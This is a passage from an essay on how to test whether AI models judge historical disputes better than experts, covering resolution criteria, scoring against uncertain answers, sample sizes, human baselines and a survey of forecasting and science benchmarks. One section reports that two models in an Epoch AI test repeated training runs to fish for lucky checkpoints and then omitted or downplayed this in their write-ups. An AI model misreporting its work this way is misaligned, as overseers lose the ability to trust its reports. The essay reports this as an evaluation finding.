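An answer is **conceded** when people who had argued for a different one accept it. They know the weak points of the evidence best and have the most reason to look for them. Scientists from both the Munich and the Münster investigations signed the 2024 paper on Hauser, and a private group whose members had all initially favored the prince theory paid for a small part of it. Colin Renfrew's concession about the steppe migration carries weight for the same reason. But an examiner shouldn't require this level, because opponents die or refuse to give in, and the test would lose many of its hardest questions.

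The cases in this section would have reached different levels if an examiner had written the questions beforehand:

| Question | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was Hauser the prince of Baden? (in 1996) | Specified | The bloodstain's history was in doubt |
| The same question (in 2024) | Conceded | Separate samples agreed, and both earlier camps signed |
| Does Eston Hemings's male line carry the Jefferson Y chromosome? | Authenticated | The samples came from living men with traced descent |
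| Did Columbus come from Spain? | None | One team has published no data, and the other's evidence is indirect |
| Did the US advisory board describe relations as on a "hair trigger"? | Authenticated | The released report contains the conclusion |
| Did Soviet leaders fear an attack during Able Archer 83? | None | The files don't record what the leaders believed |

For laboratory results, "replicated" is a sensible minimum. "Authenticated" is enough when the question is only about what a document contains, because an authentic document settles that question. Examiners could count weaker items provisionally and report the scores on them separately.

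### Do human limits come back in?

One objection is that the method was supposed to avoid relying on human graders, yet experts write these criteria and decide whether the evidence meets them. If a model's judgment is better than theirs, they may rule against it when it is right.

Recognizing an answer from decisive evidence is much easier than working it out beforehand. Bosse and colleagues rely on a similar difference when they have software draft thousands of questions and discard the bad ones, since checking a question is easier than writing a good one. Staff at the Potsdam laboratory helped settle a dispute almost two centuries old without knowing which dispute it was, because they only had to sequence two hairs correctly and didn't have to weigh the testimony of Hauser's teachers.

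This works only if the judges stick to the criteria. Suppose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20. A historian who started at 50% should now be at 95%, but one who started at 5% should be at only 51%. Both are reasoning correctly. If a question resolves only when most historians are convinced, surprising answers will take longer to resolve than expected ones, and the test will leave out the cases in which a model was right and the experts were wrong. The examiner should therefore ask whether the finding meets the written criteria, not whether the judges now believe the answer. The judges also shouldn't see the model's argument, because it might persuade them.

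The reply fails when the new evidence needs as much interpretation as the old. Using the released files to decide what Soviet leaders feared takes the same kind of judgment that the test is meant to measure. The reply also fails when everyone shares a mistaken view of what an instrument can do. The Münster team followed the guidelines of its day, but its results were misleading, and showing why took about two decades and a new technology.

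Experts can also only write criteria for answers they have thought of. An option for "none of these" helps, but someone still has to notice that the evidence supports an unlisted answer. The better a model's judgment is compared with the experts', the more often this could matter. Linguists had known for twelve years that Hittite was Indo-European before Kuryłowicz noticed that it confirmed Saussure's theory. During those years, a resolver could have had the deciding evidence and still left the question open.

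## How should answers be scored, and how many questions are needed?

Even after new evidence arrives, an examiner may be only 90% sure of the right answer. The usual Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, does not account for this doubt. The examiner can account for it by calculating the score under each possible answer, then averaging the scores, weighted by the current probability of each answer.

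### Scoring against an uncertain answer

If a model gives fever a probability of p, and the new evidence leaves fever with a probability of q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Suppose there is some doubt about whether the tooth came from King Osric's grave, so that fever is only 90% likely. The model that gave fever 70% would then have an expected score of 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13, instead of 0.09.

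| Probability the model gave to fever | Score if fever is certain | Expected score if fever is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The model that said 100% ranks first if the answer is treated as certain, but it falls behind the model that said 90% once the score allows for the doubt. The formula can also be written as (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the same for every model, so the ranking depends only on how close each model's p is to q.

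In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) use a score like the first part alone, with pooled human forecasts in place of q. They argue that scoring against the final outcome rewards a model for being certain before the evidence justified it. This score suits their aim of testing whether models react sensibly to news. To detect superhuman judgment, however, q has to come from the new evidence, because a model scored against human forecasts would lose points whenever it disagreed with people, even if it was right.

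Even then, q depends partly on what the resolver believed beforehand. The same evidence can leave one resolver at 95% and a more skeptical one at 51%. A model that assigned 95% would score 0.05 with the first resolver and 0.44 with the second. The examiner should write down the starting odds in advance, then check whether the result changes under the odds the other side in the dispute would have chosen.

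A method from Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, needs no starting odds, only the rate at which the answer key is wrong. If that rate is e whichever answer is true, the corrected score is

[(1 − e) × (score against the recorded answer) − e × (score against the other answer)] / (1 − 2e).

If the key has an error rate of 10%, the model that gave fever a 70% chance gets 0.04 when the key lists fever and 0.54 when it lists poison. If the truth is fever, the key will list fever nine times out of ten, so the average score is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.09, the same as with a perfect key. But the correction makes individual scores noisier. The gap between the two possible scores grows from 0.40 to 0.50, and with an error rate of 40% it would be 2.00. The correction also requires knowing the error rate. A laboratory could estimate it for a large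 batch of teeth by retesting some of them, but nobody can do that for a single disputed telegram.

Ignoring errors in the recorded answers would penalize models for justified confidence. Paleka and colleagues show this for the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and 5% of the answers are recorded wrongly. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability would then score better by never going below 9% or above 91%.

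### Why newsworthy cases give the wrong result

A discovery that overturns the accepted view is more likely to make the news than one that confirms it. An examiner who collects cases from the news will therefore include too many in which the accepted view was wrong.

In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, the accepted view turns out to be right 80 times. Journalists report all 20 reversals but only 20 of the 80 confirmations. A sensible forecaster gives the accepted view an 80% chance every time, scoring 0.04 when that view is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. The forecaster's average score is 0.16 over all 100 disputes but 0.34 over the 40 reported ones, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by always saying 50%.

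If only five confirmations made the news, the effect would be even stronger. The sensible forecaster would score 0.52 on the 25 reported cases, while a contrarian who always gave the accepted view a 20% chance would score 0.16. Over all 100 disputes, the sensible forecaster would score 0.16 and the contrarian 0.52.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found the same effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible prediction each time, and another deliberately added 2.5 to it. Their average squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96 across all outcomes, but 2.12 and 1.61 across the outcomes above 1.64 (roughly the highest 5%), so the second forecaster scored better on those. They also point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, people credited the economists who had predicted it with superior foresight, without asking how those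 economists did in ordinary years.

The examiner could correct the 40-case sample by counting each reported confirmation four times, which brings the sensible forecaster's score back to 0.16. But the examiner would need to know that 60 other confirmations went unreported, and could then include those cases instead.

It is better to report a separate score for the disputes where the model disagreed with the experts than for the reversals, because the examiner can identify those disputes before learning any answers. The reversals seem to be the hardest cases, but *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that even sorting predictions by outcome biases the evaluation. On the 20 reversals alone, the contrarian would score 0.04 and the sensible forecaster 0.64.

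When answers arrive can also distort the experts' predictions. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who are paid as soon as a question is settled and prefer to be paid sooner. Suppose an expert thinks fever is 40% likely, made up of a 20% chance that a laboratory will confirm it early and a 20% chance that it will be confirmed late. The expert also values an early reward 50% more than a late one. If poison could only be confirmed late, the expert would do best to state about 45% for fever. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of such exaggeration in data from a real tournament. An examiner can avoid it by asking whether a laboratory will publish the genome by a fixed date, and paying everyone on that date.

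The examiner therefore has to fix the list of questions before anyone knows the results. For a laboratory project, the list could include every tooth the team plans to sequence. If the new evidence is already out, the examiner could take every dispute in a handbook published before it, then report how many were later resolved.

### How many questions are enough?

The model and the experts should answer the same questions, so that the examiner can subtract the model's score from the experts' score on each one. If the model says 80% and the experts say 70%, the model is ahead by 0.05 when the answer is yes and behind by 0.15 when it is no. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons because a question that is hard for one participant is usually hard for the other. Subtracting removes much of the variation caused by differences in difficulty.

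Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, it is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (average advantage)².

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, a figure chosen only for illustration, detecting an average advantage of 0.02 would take n = 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.0004, or about 441 questions. Detecting an advantage of 0.05 would take about 71 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 would take 1,764. The standard deviation would be larger if the model and the experts disagreed more sharply, and doubling it would quadruple the number of questions needed.

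An advantage of 0.02 is small but not trivial. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about future events, found a gap of 0.025 between the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A test with ten famous historical disputes could reliably detect an advantage only if it were at least about 0.13, more than five times that gap.

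Asking the model each question repeatedly and averaging its answers reduces the noise, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited repetition would reduce it only to about 6.6, because the choice of questions is also partly luck. Treating ten answers to one question as ten separate questions makes the result look more precise than it is, as the documentation of *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns.

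### Questions settled by the same evidence

The figure of 441 is correct only if the questions are independent, and questions settled by the same archive usually aren't. If the files show that Moscow kept tight control over an ally, that one fact may settle a dozen questions in the same direction, and a model that guessed it would get most of them right. Questions settled by the same genome study are related because of shared ancestry and because an error in the laboratory's statistical method could affect every answer.

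Miller analyzed a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, which measures how far the average score might be off by chance. The test was therefore about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions.

A common approximation is to multiply the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per archive and r is the correlation between their score differences. If each archive settles ten questions and the correlation is 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. The examiner would need about 1,632 questions from 163 archives instead of 441 independent ones.

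Metaculus uses a simpler correction when it compares AI systems with human forecasters, giving each question in a related group of N a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Ten related questions then count as about three, close to the result of the other method. In a 2024 tournament, applying the weights moved one AI system from 18th place to 36th and another from 13th to 6th, so rankings can be unstable even with more than 100 questions. The choice of weights is partly a matter of opinion, so the examiner should make it before seeing any scores.

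A forecaster can also win by gambling when questions are related. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whether a second coin will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster who doesn't know the result says 50% for every later flip and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always says two-thirds scores about 0.22 or 0.33, depending on the toss. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time, and someone who gambles the other way wins the other half. If an examiner tests many models on one archive, the winner may be the one that made the luckiest assumption about Moscow. Testing the same models on several unrelated archives would expose this.

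### Who should the model have to beat?

The experts need the same frozen evidence set and question date as the model, and they should state probabilities before anyone knows the answer. They also shouldn't use AI systems, because the comparison would then be partly between two models.

Karger and colleagues provide a useful template. They recruited 39 superforecasters, each of whom answered at least 20 of 200 questions. About halfway through the nine-day exercise, participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons. The researchers scored the median forecast for each question, based on eight people on average. At the same rate, 441 historical questions would require about 86 specialists answering about 41 questions each. The questions would also have to match each specialist's field, because an expert on the Kremlin couldn't fill in for an expert on Bronze Age burials.

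The examiner should score both individual historians and groups, because averaging forecasts gives groups an advantage. Suppose three historians give fever 60%, 80% and 90%, and the answer is fever. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.07. The mean of their forecasts is about 77%, which scores 0.054. The mean forecast can never have a worse Brier score than its members have on average, since squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately. A model could therefore score better than the typical historian but worse than a panel of historians.

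The examiner also has to choose the experts before seeing the results. Picking the best of 30 historians afterwards would mostly reward luck and would be unfair to the model. Past performance is a better guide, at least in forecasting. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year. Historians have no such records, so the examiner might have to run a qualifying round first.

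A baseline can also become outdated. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its operators use statistical adjustments to compare them with those of newer models that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures models against a "frozen" snapshot of people working largely alone. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, and the original exercise did include a group stage. But the objection to comparing scores on different questions is sound. A historical test can avoid this problem by giving people and models the same questions at the same time.

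### Can published opinions replace a panel?

Recruiting 86 or more specialists would be expensive, but the opinions historians have already published on many disputes are a poor substitute. Few historians give probabilities, and there seems to be no established way to work them out from prose. The penalty for a wrong answer would be 0.81 if "almost certainly" means 90%, but 0.98 if it means 99%. A book from 1990 also relies on less evidence than a model would have in 2026, and historians with unusual views may have more reason to publish than those who agree with everyone else.

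The model's training data probably includes the same books, too. Paleka and colleagues raise this problem for forecasting, where a model can match human accuracy by copying human predictions. They suggest giving the model those predictions and measuring how much it improves on them. An examiner could do the same with historians' published views.

Published opinions can still support a rough comparison between the model's choice of side and the majority's. The examiner would record the majority view on each dispute beforehand and count only the disputes where the model disagreed with it. With 30 independent disagreements, the model would have to be right in at least 21 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reaching that score would show that the model had improved on the published majority, but not that it could beat specialists who had studied the same evidence.

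### When would "superhuman" be justified?

An examiner should call a model's judgment superhuman only if the model beat the pooled answers of a panel of leading specialists on a list of questions fixed in advance. The 95% confidence interval for the model's average advantage, after allowing for related questions, should lie entirely above zero. The advantage should also remain when the examiner leaves out the questions from any one archive or laboratory.

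In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, and acknowledged that this fits parity better than outperformance. But finding no significant difference doesn't by itself establish parity, because a small test will fail to distinguish almost any two participants. To establish parity, the examiner would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

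The examiner also has to name the model in advance or correct for the number of models tested. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's warning that, with enough attempts, some system will pass "by chance". If 20 models were exactly as good as the panel and their results were independent, at least one would appear significantly better about 40% of the time.

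Suppose a named model beats the panel by an average of 0.03. If the standard error is 0.01, the confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.05, and the examiner can call the model superhuman on that kind of question. If related questions raise the standard error to 0.02, the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07. Because that interval includes zero, the examiner can no longer call the model superhuman.

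## How well do current models do on the closest existing tests?

No published study appears to have tested how often language models correctly answer questions that archives or ancient genomes later settled. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a June 2026 survey, reports that researchers had not systematically evaluated dedicated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on historical or archaeological tasks. In studies of vintage models, Underwood and colleagues tested whether answers fit their period and Luo and colleagues tested whether models could recall events, but neither team asked a model to judge a dispute.

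The closest attempt is an informal experiment by Danziger, an art historian. *I Asked ChatGPT to Solve an 800-Year-Old Italian Mystery* (2025) recounts how years of reading convinced him that the people of Florence did not build their baptistery on their own, and that Pope Gregory VII led the effort after his election in 1073. Newser's *Why AI Couldn't Crack an 11th-Century Italian Mystery* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all failed to reach the same conclusion. Danziger had published it in 2024, so it may have been in their training data. But the conclusion was his own interpretation rather than a later find, so a model that disagreed with him wasn't necessarily wrong. The experiment also covered only one question, and the models are now a year old.

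Forecasting and science provide much better evidence, because answers there arrive by the hundred.

### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that no model can therefore have read the answers. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

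In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of the best models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called the gap "modest" in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several systems had probably reached parity. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to one side about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters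 on dataset questions.

The first of three main objections from Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, is to the human baseline from 2024. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters have answered no questions in common. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

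The second objection is that the questions are short-range and rich in data, which favors machines. The institute values market questions because they often require judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which sports and climate databases can resolve. This doesn't fully rebut the institute's point, since a question that is easy to resolve can still be hard to forecast. But past data helps a lot in forecasting both of these, and much less in forecasting a coup or a treaty negotiation.

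The third is copying. For each market question, forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn on the benchmark's index, where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
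|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen, and none clearly beat it once Dominus adjusted for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both had seen the prices, so access to them doesn't favor either side. That access matters more when applying these results to historical disputes, which have no market price. Without a price, the baseline models were barely better than a coin toss, though they also lacked the search tools that the leading systems use.

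A live contest at Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been ahead by 20 points. In the individual rankings, people still took the top four places. Hatch correctly objects that Metaculus's professionals aren't Good Judgment superforecasters, who work in teams, but two contests with different people and questions have now produced similar results.

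Stories of AI systems making large profits are weak evidence because people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell anyone. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. In September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% when market odds were in the low 90s, and the cut came. But these results cover only a handful of closely related decisions.

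The evidence is consistent with rough parity on short-range questions that have been widely written about. It doesn't show superhuman forecasting, as the institute acknowledges. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which would be a fairer comparison, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The result of an experiment, like the answer to a historical dispute, is a fact about the world and not about what people will do next. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, uses 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Specialists described each experiment's setup and measurements but held back the result. Fifteen models and a separate group of specialists then predicted the result by choosing from a list, writing an answer or giving a number.

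The models got between 14% and 26% right, and the human specialists about 20%. Some models therefore beat the specialists, but even the best was wrong about three times out of four, so "superhuman" accuracy on this test is still low.

The specialists and the models differed more in how well they could tell which results they were able to predict. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered infeasible and about 80% of the time on questions they considered feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time even when they were very confident and rated the question highly feasible. A scientist could therefore have used the specialists' ratings to pick out their best predictions, but the models' ratings and confidence would not have identified their good ones.

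Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. The strongest models in the study, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The result is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging what models can do now.

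### Being right and being popular

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test, with more than 30,000 items about research. For each item, a model gets a frozen collection of evidence from before a cutoff, with no internet access, and must predict what happened afterwards. For example, it may have to choose which of four papers from one conference will get the most citations. Agents that could explore the evidence with software tools did much better than models answering directly when a task required gathering information from many places, but their advantage was smaller on other tasks.

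The paper calls its method "semi-verifiable". Anyone can count a paper's citations, but citations are an imperfect sign of a good idea. The historians' selection of diplomatic cables had the same weakness when used as an answer key.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested systems that propose research questions in astronomy. The systems worked from papers published by the end of 2020. A judge then looked through papers from 2021 to 2026 to see whether astronomers had answered each question, made progress on it, asked it themselves or ignored it, and whether later work had refuted its premise. One question challenged a claim that a planet outside the solar system had very little water in its atmosphere, and three later analyses found that the claim was wrong.

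The best method depended on the measure. When a language model simply proposed questions, later papers took up 96% of them, compared with 73% of the questions a program generated from random templates. But astronomers had answered only 15% of the language model's questions and refuted none of their premises, and they had answered 11% of the template questions. Methods that first mapped the evidence in the older papers did far better, as astronomers had answered 39% of their questions and 13% had led to a refuted premise. Language models seem to be good at proposing questions that sound like what astronomers will discuss, which is a different skill from finding a weak point in the evidence.

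| Outcome | What it records |
|---|---|
| Result of an experiment (SciPredict) | A measurement |
| Score on an AI leaderboard (Proof of Time) | A measurement |
| A researcher's next topic (Proof of Time) | What someone did, whether or not it was a good idea |
| Citations (Proof of Time) | Popularity |
| Conference awards (Proof of Time) | A committee's opinion |
| Later papers took up the question (astronomy) | Attention, as judged by a reader |
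| Later papers refuted the premise (astronomy) | A finding, as judged by a reader |

The last two rows depend on readers' judgments, which is a serious weakness. Two people labeled 90 items independently, and their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leading AI models agreed with one another at 0.60, so checking one AI judge against another would have made the labels look more than three times as reliable as the human comparison suggests. Mao concludes that the categories were at fault, though the comparisons between methods came out the same way under three different judges. Anyone testing models on historical disputes should therefore have two people independently apply the resolution criteria to a trial batch before scoring any model.

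Mao has also sealed 200 new questions from four systems, dated 17 August 2026, to score against papers from 2027 to 2030. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) recommends the same step to reduce contamination, but its own results come from papers that had already appeared.

### When the experts' answer is wrong

Both of those studies treat the later record as correct, but Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had to correct their answer key for *TheoPhysEval* during the test. They collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. Most of the problems would take a world expert a day or less. The specialists typically changed a calculation from one of their own papers, for example from five dimensions to four, so that nobody could look up the answer. Each problem ended in a number or another result that a program could check.

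OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Astra solved 46 without web access, so it seems to have memorized much of the literature that the problems rely on.

Astra's score was initially lower because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. When the specialists checked their own solutions to those questions, they found subtle mistakes, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

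This could happen in any test where experts supply the answers, and it would be more common with better models. The physicists could fix it because a calculation contains everything needed to check it, but historians who wrote the key to a disputed question could not recalculate how King Osric died. If they changed their answer after seeing the model's, it would be hard to know whether they were correcting a mistake or giving in to a persuasive argument. Delayed ground truth avoids this problem because the correction comes from later evidence, such as a tooth or a file, provided that the reading of that evidence isn't in doubt.

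### Inventing a method the models had not seen

Astra's problems could be solved with known methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which the models had to come up with the method. The target was a recent human technique for improving a language model after its main training by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on this technique. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips, had no internet access, and was told to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

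Neither model came close to the human method's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its technique made training much slower. At equal running time, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Similarly, no run produced a fundamentally new method in offline experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026.

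The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let luck raise the best score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described this as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Someone who graded only the write-ups could have concluded that both models had succeeded. Epoch's researchers found otherwise because they had the logs and could compare the measured scores. On a historical question, a later genome gives graders the same advantage over a panel of readers.

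The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Epoch chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish, and nobody knows how many researchers tried for a similar gain that year and failed. The test also had only one target, so it can't show how models would do on others. But two newer models whose training data probably included the paper still didn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

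### Why scores on known history measure something else

The best-known history test requires much less of a model. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, uses a database with 36,000 entries on 600 past societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. A typical entry records whether a society had something, such as writing. The model chooses among four answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. In 2024 the best of seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

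Those models are long out of date, but the test's more important limitation is that its answers are what scholars and their assistants had already concluded. Even a score of 100% would show only that a model can reproduce what experts believe, including their mistakes. If a model answered that a society had writing and the database recorded that it did not, the model would lose the point even if archaeologists dug up a tablet with that society's writing on it the next year. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), a newer test built around the Chinese imperial examinations, also grades models on history that scholars already know.

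The database could still be useful for a real test of judgment. Its "inferred" entries are experts' judgments about the past where direct evidence is missing or thin, recorded with reasons and references. An examiner could record a model's probabilities for all of these entries now, then score the ones that later excavations confirm or overturn. The experts' entries would provide a rough baseline, and the questions would be chosen before anyone knew which finds would make the news.

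### What carries over to disputes about the past?

The main strength of AI forecasters, speed, may matter less for history. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks that their judgment is generally worse than people's but that their speed makes up for it. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, though a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A historian can read the important sources on Osric, which are a chronicle, a letter and a doctor's notes, in an afternoon. Speed would help much more with the AMTRUNK question, where the useful detail could be anywhere in many reports and memoirs. A model could also collect hundreds of old rumors of poisoning to see how often they proved true, though it would still have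 to judge which ones resemble Osric's case.

In retrodiction, a model also can't test its answer and try again. Epoch's models could test an idea, measure the result and change course, and they still fell short. Astra could write a program to check its physics. Nobody can rerun the banquet of 1487, so a model can't find out by experiment that its plausible account is wrong.

The one physics problem that no model solved is also the one most like a historical dispute. Models had to find the equation that had produced a given curve, which means reasoning backwards from a trace to its cause. Chandra and colleagues note that the person who set the problem had information that the solver lacked, and that the solution involved some play on the terms of the question. One awkwardly worded problem proves very little, but the near-perfect total on the other 49 is weaker evidence about retrodiction than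 it seems, because disputes about the past often lack the information needed to reach an answer, while a well-posed calculation always contains it.

That makes it especially important for a model to recognize when the evidence can't settle a question. In SciPredict, the specialists could do this but the models of late 2025 could not. Forecasting systems have probably improved at it since then, because a system that is confidently wrong most of the time can't match superforecasters on the Brier score. It is unknown whether the improvement extends to old chronicles, since skill doesn't always carry over even between similar tasks. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash,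 than at ordinary ones.

A reasonable guess is that the best systems of late 2026 would do about as well as good specialists on disputes with many documents and a short list of possible answers. They would probably do worse on a problem like Saussure's, where they would first have to think of an answer nobody has proposed.

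## Does success on settled questions justify trust on unsettled ones?

Suppose a future model beats a panel of leading historians on several hundred disputes that archival and genomic evidence later settles. Once those disputes are settled, nobody needs the model's opinion on them. The result matters mostly if it gives people a reason to trust the model on disputes that are still open.

The argument for trusting it is that the model judged better than the experts wherever anyone could check, so it probably judges better elsewhere too. This depends on four premises:

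1. The score measures judgment, not memory or luck.
2. Open questions call for the same skill as settled ones.
3. The model reports its real judgment even when nobody can check it.
4. The model didn't earn its score by learning how examiners tend to rule.

Sealed predictions and enough independent questions can show that the score isn't due to memory or luck. The other premises are harder to establish.

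### Does the skill carry over?

Let r be the correlation, across forecasters, between skill on settled questions and skill on open ones. A model that is one standard deviation above average on settled questions should then be about r standard deviations above average on open ones, so it keeps most of its lead if r is 0.8 and almost none if r is 0.1. But nobody can calculate r without scores on the open questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI systems that do safety research. Developers can train such a system on tasks they can grade, but they can't directly measure how well it does on tasks they can't grade.

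Evidence from human forecasters offers little support for extending trust from settled questions to unsettled ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted both near-term events and long-run dangers to humanity. After 38 questions had resolved, the institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Knowing who had been accurate therefore didn't help anyone choose between opposing views of those risks. The result doesn't show that accurate forecasters misjudge long-run risks, because nobody knows the right answers yet. The 38 questions were also a weak test of judgment, since individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change.

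Even on settled questions, whether experts or superforecasters were more accurate depended on the subject. Experts gave the actual progress on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave it 9.7%. But superforecasters came closer on the cost of green hydrogen and on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Similarly, a model that is better than historians at answering questions about royal deaths may not be better at answering questions about the Kremlin.

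### Questions that never get settled

A more basic objection is that settled questions differ from unsettled ones. Soviet files settled whether there were nuclear warheads in Cuba, because people had shipped, counted and guarded them, but not whether the commander there would have used them if Cuba had been invaded. Many questions in policy and strategy are like the one about the commander. Ethical questions are even less like the settled ones, since it isn't clear what kind of discovery could settle them.

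How much success on settled questions justifies trust on unsettled ones depends on why the unsettled ones are still open. If one ministry's files burned and another's survived, the fire had nothing to do with how hard the questions were. A model that did well on questions settled by the surviving files has probably done about equally well on those the burned files would have settled.

The case for such trust is weaker for questions of strategy. An examiner can break the question about the commander into parts, such as what orders he had and whether he could reach Moscow, and documents can settle some of them. But someone still has to combine the parts, and that step can't be checked against any document. Bowkis and colleagues consider combining evidence one of the hardest tasks to supervise, because separate findings often share a hidden assumption.

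An examiner can also look for a trend among the settled questions. Suppose a model's lead over the experts is large on who signed an order, smaller on who proposed it, and smaller again on what the signer hoped to achieve. The lead would probably be smaller still on the unsettled question of what the signer would have done in other circumstances. If the lead were steady across the three settled questions, trusting the model on the unsettled one would be more reasonable, though still a guess.

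The reply does little to justify trust on ethical questions. Later evidence can show that a policy killed more people than its supporters expected, and a model may be good at predicting this. It doesn't follow that the model is good at judging how many deaths a policy's benefits could justify.

### Answers nobody can check

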